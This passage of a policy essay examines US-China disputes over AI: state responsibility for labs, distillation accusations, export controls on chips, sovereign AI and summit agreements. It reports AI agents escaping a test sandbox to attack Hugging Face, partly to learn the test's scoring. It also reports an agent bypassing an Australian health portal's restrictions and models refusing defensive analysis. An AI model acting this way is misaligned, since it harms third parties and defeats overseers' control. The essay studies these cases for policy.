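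Under the effective control test, the United States would be responsible for a lab's intrusion only if officials had directed that operation. Defence contracts, early access to models and even a large shareholding would not be enough. Similarly, China would not be responsible for Moonshot's actions just because Chinese government bodies hold shares in it, or because of a general legal duty to help the intelligence services if officials had not used it. The overall control test might cover a lab that plans cyber operations jointly with an agency, but the tribunal designed it for militias, and it is poorly suited to software companies.

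A state may also have a duty to prevent harm from its territory, whoever causes it. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that this duty also binds states in cyberspace. Britain and Israel doubt that governments have yet accepted it as a specific legal rule for cyberspace.

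Such a duty would suit AI incidents fairly well, since the injured state would have to show that the other government knew, or perhaps should have known, about the danger, but not that anyone gave an order. Knowledge is easier to show when a government has early access to models. If it had tested a model before release and watched it escape from a test environment, it could not easily claim to be unaware of the danger when the model did the same thing abroad.

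Legal attribution matters most when a state wants to respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act, because it may take one only against the state responsible. Governments can accuse each other in public on suspicion alone, and they can usually restrict exports or ban a foreign company's products on the same basis.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, is common throughout the industry. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models at "industrial scale" and without permission. The agencies allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the companies have extracted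 billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024.

American companies restrict access from China to their models. According to the agencies, the Chinese labs got around the restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide who the customer is. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched routes when a company blocked one. Some collected the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

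The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but do not allege that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns. Under the four articles, a state's awareness of an act is not enough to attribute the act to that state. The duty to prevent harm would support Washington's case only if distillation violates the rights of the United States as a state, and breaking a company's terms of use does not obviously do that.

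The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so perhaps only the dates are wrong. Still, the agencies published little of their evidence, so errors like this make their other claims harder to trust.

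China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It complained that the American agencies had tied individual companies' interests to national security, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese firms. Liu Wei, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, accused Washington of forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military.

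After accusing each other of backing their companies, both governments backed their own. The American agencies urged labs, cloud providers, the government and allies to share intelligence about distillation. In Beijing, the accused companies mostly kept quiet while two ministries responded on their behalf, which made the companies look a little more like arms of the state. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

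The episode matches the five steps quite well, but it is weak evidence that a mistake about control caused the dispute. The American agencies objected that distillation threatened American technological leadership, and they would presumably have objected whoever was responsible. They did not claim that the state had decided on the distillation, so as far as anyone can tell, they were not wrong about who did. The dispute also did limited damage. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington as planned and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

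### Mythos inside the NSA

American AI companies face similar suspicion. In early June 2026, reports suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to a Financial Times report summarised in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, Anthropic had put about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt it to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

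It is unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation or whether the engineers had any part in one. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

A Chinese analyst could draw two different conclusions about Anthropic from this. The company publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its contracts and sued, which is about as strong a sign of independence as a company can give. But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, apparently kept the model. An analyst responsible for China's power grid will probably care more about the engineers than about the lawsuit. Legally, the company's independence would not absolve Washington, because an intrusion by NSA staff is an act of the United States no matter who built the software.

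In a signed article on 13 September in the Chinese internet regulator's journal, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber pose a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack (Stan 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, found no allegation that anyone had used either model against China.

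Chen warned about what "some countries and organizations" could now do, without saying whether the labs act for Washington. This supports the capability explanation, because a model that can find flaws in bulk is dangerous to China whoever controls it. Control still affects the size of the danger, since China would have less to fear from a Mythos that the NSA could not use.

### Agents that escaped

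Those disputes concerned deliberate acts, but in July 2026 an American lab's agents attacked another company without anyone at the lab intending it. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not say whose it was. A few days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Hendrix 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

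OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The agent escaped from an environment OpenAI had considered highly isolated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to meet the goal of the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

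Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The leading American models had refused to process the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Anyone can run open weights, as these American defenders did, so an investigator who finds a Chinese model behind an intrusion has learned very little about whether China was responsible.

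On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, and it bypassed the portal's restrictions when they blocked it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. The agent read non-public files but, as far as investigators know, no patient records.

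Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the government opened an investigation. Albanese treated the breach as the company's fault and did not suggest that Washington had ordered it. But this case was easy to judge because Australia is a close American ally, OpenAI had admitted the breach, and the portal held little of military value.

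Beijing would have had far more reason to suspect the US government if the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server. It would have found an American model with its safeguards against hacking turned down, made by a company that sells to the Pentagon and gives officials early access to its models. It would then have heard nothing for twelve weeks. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but each would also fit a covert operation. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank, told Channel 4 News that the two countries need a way to convince each other that an agent acted on its own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks such an incident would be more dangerous when trust is low, because nobody would know whether the model had malfunctioned or the attack was deliberate.

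Washington would be just as suspicious of an agent from a Chinese lab, especially since private Chinese AI companies routinely supply the military. Beijing would deny any involvement, but it routinely denies hacking operations, including ones that Western researchers have traced to it, so a truthful denial would sound no different.

### Can intelligence services tell the difference?

Most of this danger disappears if intelligence services can find out who gave the order, and they often can. The makers of the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues pointing to North Korea, but American officials traced it to Russian military intelligence within weeks, according to press reports at the time.

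American agencies also distinguish between Chinese actors. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized the domains of two hacking platforms and blamed a state-sponsored Chinese group. China rejected the charge and accused the NSA of hacking its national time service, according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*. Within about two weeks of the seizures, the agencies accused the six labs of distillation but alleged only that the Chinese government probably knew. Companies can also make such distinctions. Anthropic traced part of one Chinese-speaking hacking group to two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, though they could still have been working for the state.

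But people made the decisions in all these cases. People receive orders and salaries and talk to their colleagues, and a spy agency can detect some of that. A runaway agent acts without orders, so there are none to intercept. To show that no order existed, a government would need the lab's internal records, such as METR's evidence about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI would be reluctant to open such records to China's Ministry of State Security, which might not believe them anyway.

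Attribution also takes time. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that its quality depends on the available time, skill and resources and on the political stakes. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. The breached system was a statistics portal, so the case shows little about what Australia's intelligence service can do. But an agent that enters a power company's network may leave a government little time to identify who is responsible.

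Good intelligence may not settle a public dispute. Officials often cannot publish their best evidence without exposing how they got it, and a leader who privately accepts that a company acted alone may still find it useful to blame the state.

The objection seems strong for long, planned campaigns against networks that intelligence services watch closely. In peacetime, a mistake about an AI company would therefore probably lead to accusations and restrictions, and the two governments would have time to correct it. The risk is much greater if the incident happens during a separate crisis, such as one over Taiwan, when officials already expect an attack and have only hours to decide whether the incident is that attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who welcomes the planned hotline but wrote in November that it is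 unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

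## How control over access to AI creates disputes with other countries

Governments can also have disputes over AI even when everybody knows who did what. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop serving a foreign customer within minutes, and its government may be able to force it to. The customer could be a ministry, an army or a power company that has built its work around the model.

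### Who can close a hub

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call the general form of this power weaponized interdependence. Money, data and goods move through networks that tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. Companies build hubs for profit and efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the panopticon effect) or to shut them out (the chokepoint effect).

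The state also needs laws and agencies that let it compel the hub's operator. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries messages between the world's banks. The United States and its allies could make it hand over records, and in 2012 the European Union made it disconnect Iranian banks. American agencies could make internet companies hand over data but had no legal means of making them cut off another country.

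A frontier lab that sells access over the internet is a hub of this kind, but it also makes its own decisions about which customers to accept. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as something any "actor" can exploit, which would include a company. A foreign customer therefore depends on both the lab and the lab's government, and either can end the customer's access without the other's agreement. Good relations with Washington may not help much if the lab decides to withdraw, since governments find it easier to forbid a service than to compel one.

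Suppose the lab and its government each have a hypothetical 5% chance of cutting off a particular country's access in any year, independently of each other. The country would then have a 64% chance of being cut off at least once within ten years, compared with 40% if only one of them had that power. In practice the two decisions are probably related, but a ministry planning a system that must last a decade would still have good reason to worry about losing access.

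### When the company decides

The clearest wartime precedent is Starlink, though it is not an AI service. Musk's only authority for refusing to extend coverage near Crimea was his control of SpaceX. Press reports in July 2025 alleged that he had also ordered engineers to switch off coverage in parts of Ukraine during its autumn 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX called the reports inaccurate.

In June 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government some say over the service. Ukraine's access was still not secure. In February 2025 American negotiators reportedly raised the possibility of cutting Starlink off while pressing Kyiv for a deal on minerals, though Musk denied it. Poland, which pays for many of Ukraine's terminals, said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. The EU is building its own satellite network, IRIS², at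 a cost of about €10.6 billion, but it will not be ready until around 2030.

Microsoft made a similar decision about an Israeli military unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September, without being told to by any government, it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, citing terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Unit 8200 had reportedly already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israeli officials said the cut-off had not harmed their operations, and it caused no visible dispute with Washington, as one would expect when the customer can switch to another provider.

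Also in September 2025, Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever that company operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services. Anthropic estimated that the decision cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.AI, almost immediately offered to help Claude's customers switch to its own models. Other customers presumably turned to the resellers that American agencies described a year later.

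Anthropic's rule closely resembles an American export control, and in November 2026 the US government adopted one with a similar ownership test. A Chinese official would find it hard to believe that the company acted on its own in 2025, though all the public evidence suggests it did.

### When the government decides

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to serve the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is still unclear who decided how to apply the sanctions.

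The court then chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. In April 2025, Microsoft had tried to reassure Europeans by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise has some value, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic shows that a company can fight such a case and lose.

European sanctions can also cut off a foreign company's access to American technology. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended its services to the refiner. The Indian government had no part in either decision. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

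Washington's involvement in Anthropic's Mythos began in April 2026, when White House officials opposed the company's plan to give access to about 70 more organisations, on top of the 50 or so that already had it. They objected on security grounds, and some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many without slowing the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The list had still grown to roughly 200 by June, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

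The Commerce Department then issued an order on 12 June that covered Fable 5 as well as Mythos. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept a preview version of Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American organisations. Their foreign employees needed no export licence, but organisations not on the list still did, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos when ENISA could not. The White House had cleared both models by 1 July, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026).

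This was a chokepoint in the full sense, and export control law provided the legal means that Farrell and Newman had found missing for the internet. The officials said they feared that hostile intelligence services might misuse the model, which supports the capability explanation. But private control probably made the harm to allies more likely, because Anthropic had chosen its own foreign partners and Washington had no obligations to them.

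### Chips in other people's countries

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 applies to chips in data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and ByteDance and other Chinese companies were driving much of the Malaysian growth.

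Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre in any country that gives a restricted company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain other places, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At typical efficiency, 750 H100s would need roughly two years to match the computing used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023.

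The limit covers one data centre, or several that share work. A Chinese company could therefore still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, enough to run models for customers but of little use for training a large one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

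The legal authority for this rule is open to challenge. The department's export bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such rentals. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which the law firm takes as evidence of a split inside the government.

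Much of the burden of US export controls falls on countries friendly to the United States. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports. A Malaysian cloud company must ask permission for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import by filing reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces new licence requirements, with exceptions for preapproved organisations, and that Israeli chip designers without existing approval will face immediate disruption. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will consider how well each country polices its own exports when deciding on licences, and may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

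Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The rule should help the country win licences, and it gives Malaysian officials information they need themselves. But Malaysia is now partly enforcing an American policy towards China, one of its largest trading partners.

Events in Washington influenced the rule's timing a good deal. It appeared days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and in the week that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to visit China with Trump. Officials wanted the rule because they feared Chinese AI, but the domestic fight may explain why it reached data-centre owners in Johor in November, roughly as the spillover explanation predicts.

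### Selling the American stack

The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to support exports of the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. One aim was to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", as quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026).

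Groups of companies could apply if they excluded Chinese companies and technology and together offered hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The company that owned or adapted the model had to be at least 51% American-owned, and hardware met the other main requirement if 51% of its content by value was American. The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 groups.

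According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, nineteen companies lead these consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of the consortia's packages. The chosen consortia also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. This support does not guarantee sales. The programme's name now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", because the administration prefers that term.

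On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters said in *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* that it could not verify the report. The champions and the consortia are probably the same thing. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, the champions would sell packages of chips and models and get the same benefits as the consortia, and the department published its list the next day. Stan, however, still described the champions as a separate announcement to come on 19 November.

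If the US government calls Anthropic one of its champions, American diplomats will be recommending to foreign governments a company that the Pentagon officially regards as a supply chain risk. The champion label also makes attribution harder, because a lab that carries it will struggle to persuade Beijing that it is just a business.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, and warn that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This worry seems fair, since Microsoft and IBM have been selling to foreign governments for decades. Trust is a harder problem, because a government that buys the full American package gets chips, models and applications that all depend on US export law, and it will have seen the United States switch off two models in June.

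### Chinese open weights

China's strongest offer to these buyers is an open-weight model, which they can run themselves and nobody else can switch off. Farrell and Newman note that goods are unlikely to give any state this kind of power if they have many sellers and don't need network infrastructure. Open-weight models come close to meeting both conditions. When a ministry runs its own copy, neither the developer nor Beijing can read what its staff type into it.

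Usage is hard to measure because nobody has to report running a downloaded model. The best figures I know of come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at about 16%. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while automated software may fetch the same file every day.

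OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic, measured by the text processed, over the previous year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, often on price, and the figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Google.

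In January 2026 Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 43% in Russia, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, countries where American services are mostly unavailable. Microsoft sells a competing product and based the estimates on its own data. The estimates mostly cover DeepSeek's app, which runs on DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek can withdraw it as easily as Anthropic can withdraw Claude.

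Countries that use Chinese open-weight models still depend on China in some ways. The developer can stop publishing new versions, or Beijing can delay them if its draft export rules become final, and an old model falls behind within months. A foreign ministry that uses a Chinese model may also get answers shaped by Chinese censorship, although users can retrain the model.

Freely available AI models still need chips to run on. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips. The United States had just warned that using those chips anywhere in the world could break its export rules, and her office withdrew the statement within about a day. The United States could not stop Malaysia from using the free model, but it could put pressure on Malaysia over the chips.

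### Does sovereign AI reduce dependence?

Sovereign AI is supposed to let countries avoid these disputes. The table compares what some of the main programmes would put under local control with what they would still have to get from abroad.

| Who | Money and projects | Under local control | Still dependent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion planned for up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each; €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML for the French lab Mistral | Data centres, and Mistral's models and staff | American-designed chips, mostly Nvidia's |
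| Gulf states | Up to 300,000 American chips for Qatar through 2028; a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a partner; Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company | Land, electricity and some of the chips | US licences and monitoring, and American operators |
| India | About $1.2 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, which offers some 38,000 subsidised processors and supports the lab Sarvam | Models for Indian languages, and cheap computing for researchers | Imported chips |
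| Russia | Models from Sberbank and Yandex; a target of adding more than 11 trillion roubles (about $140 billion) to the economy with AI by 2030 | The main consumer services | Chips that get around sanctions, and Chinese open weights, on which T-Bank built its models |

Most of these programmes shift the dependence from models to chips. This still helps, because a chip cut-off takes effect much more slowly. A lab can withdraw an online model in an afternoon, but a government that runs its own copy of a model on its own chips keeps it even if relations collapse, and suffers only as the chips age and it cannot buy better ones. It would have years to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

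Gulf states have bought a place in the American AI system, with less independence than their spending suggests. Under the deal announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips will go to data centres run by American companies. The rest are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and American officials will keep checking who uses them, including remotely. The Emirati company G42 had to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Gulf states still have some bargaining power, since the data centres are on their territory and use their electricity.

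India has more reason than most countries to want alternatives, because of the Nayara affair and because the Biden administration planned to cap India's chip imports under its AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally scrapped. But $1.2 billion would pay for only a small fraction of a frontier lab's computing, and Sarvam's models are far from the frontier. They could still keep basic public services running in Hindi or Tamil if American labs withdrew, and India may not need more from them than that.

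Russia is the strongest evidence that a country cut off from one supplier of AI can come to depend on another. Sanctions and the American labs' own rules have cut it off from American AI, and Putin said in November 2025 that Russia could not accept reliance on foreign models. Russian companies have nevertheless turned to Chinese models, which suits China and gives Russia little bargaining power.

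Europe is the only one of the four with a hub of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and everyone in the table ultimately depends on them. In 2019 the Dutch government, after heavy American lobbying, stopped ASML from shipping its best machine to China. The Netherlands had the legal right to do this, but it probably would not have done so without American pressure.

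## Whether governments can make agreements that bind their AI companies

A government can block chip shipments on its own. But the United States and China would need an agreement to slow the riskiest kinds of AI development, or even to warn each other about runaway agents, and private companies would carry out most of it.

For governments to make an agreement that binds their AI companies, each side needs a negotiator whom the other believes and enough authority to make its labs comply. Both sides also need a way to check compliance and a penalty that outweighs the gains from cheating. Missile agreements have the same requirements, but governments own the missiles, so their authority over them is clear.

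### Bargaining at home and abroad

In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments while also bargaining with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home whose consent the leader needs. Putnam called the set of deals that could win this consent a government's win-set. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

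Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China are negotiating how many days a lab must wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. Congress, the Pentagon and the American labs would all accept up to 60 days. Beijing wants at least 30 because its labs are behind and could use the time to catch up, so any wait from 30 to 60 days would work. But if the Pentagon instead refuses to go above 20, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one.

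A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If the American side can show that Congress will never accept more than 35 days, Beijing may settle for 35. But a small win-set raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but chooses not to.

The range of agreements that could win approval in the United States changed in November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump is now less able to deliver what he promises. She adds that Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington, where the Treasury and Commerce secretaries have quarrelled over chip exports, and "don't really know who they can talk to". The new Congress may well be more willing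 than the last one to pass binding safety rules, but it may be less willing to let Trump trade chips for Chinese cooperation.

Some labs want more restraint than the president does. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Trump refused. At least on this question, the labs' consent was probably easier to get than that of the president, who would negotiate any agreement.

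### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. At their Beijing summit in May they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. At the Washington summit in September they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November they discussed military AI, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

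The two governments' accounts match closely for September and less well for Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | A bilateral channel for "SI" (super intelligence) incidents | The same, for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits, next by November | The same, next in November | Whether companies take part |
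| Terminology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The foreign ministry still wrote "AI" | Little of substance |
| Military use (Shenzhen) | Humans always involved in military decisions, and no autonomy in major military actions | AI should remain under human control | What a "major" action is, and how much a human must do |
| Regulation (Shenzhen) | Both leaders want moderate safety rules | Both countries should prevent AI security risks | What the joint guardrails are |

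The American account of September comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Shenzhen commitment on military use comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and later only of major operations. The first wording would cover an AI system that picks a supply route, but the second might not cover a drone that picks a single target.

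Xi's reported words were vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, without mentioning weapons. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's summary of that meeting echoed the White House statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2026 commitment covers far more than nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that China made it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

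None of this requires much of companies yet. Both governments command their own armies, so a promise about military decisions hardly involves the labs. The incident channel does involve them, because they usually learn of an incident first. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could not have used the channel to warn Beijing during those weeks unless OpenAI had already told Washington. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring labs to report quickly, which the September agreement does not include.

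Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the Shenzhen statements into writing there, but they also have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

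### A limit on how capable models may become

An agreement that bound companies would limit what they can build. OpenAI's leaders proposed one on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs showing that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity as the main measure.

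Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each step, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%, its log-perplexity is 0.84 and its perplexity is e^0.84, or 2.3. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better.

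OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants labs to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a definite milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

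Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. He compared perplexity with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, where higher is better. The OpenAI figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
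|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. The o-series models gained most of their ability from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results after it has learned to predict text and hardly changes its perplexity. Kaplan expects that labs under a perplexity limit would rely on reinforcement learning even more. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit could make models less safe.

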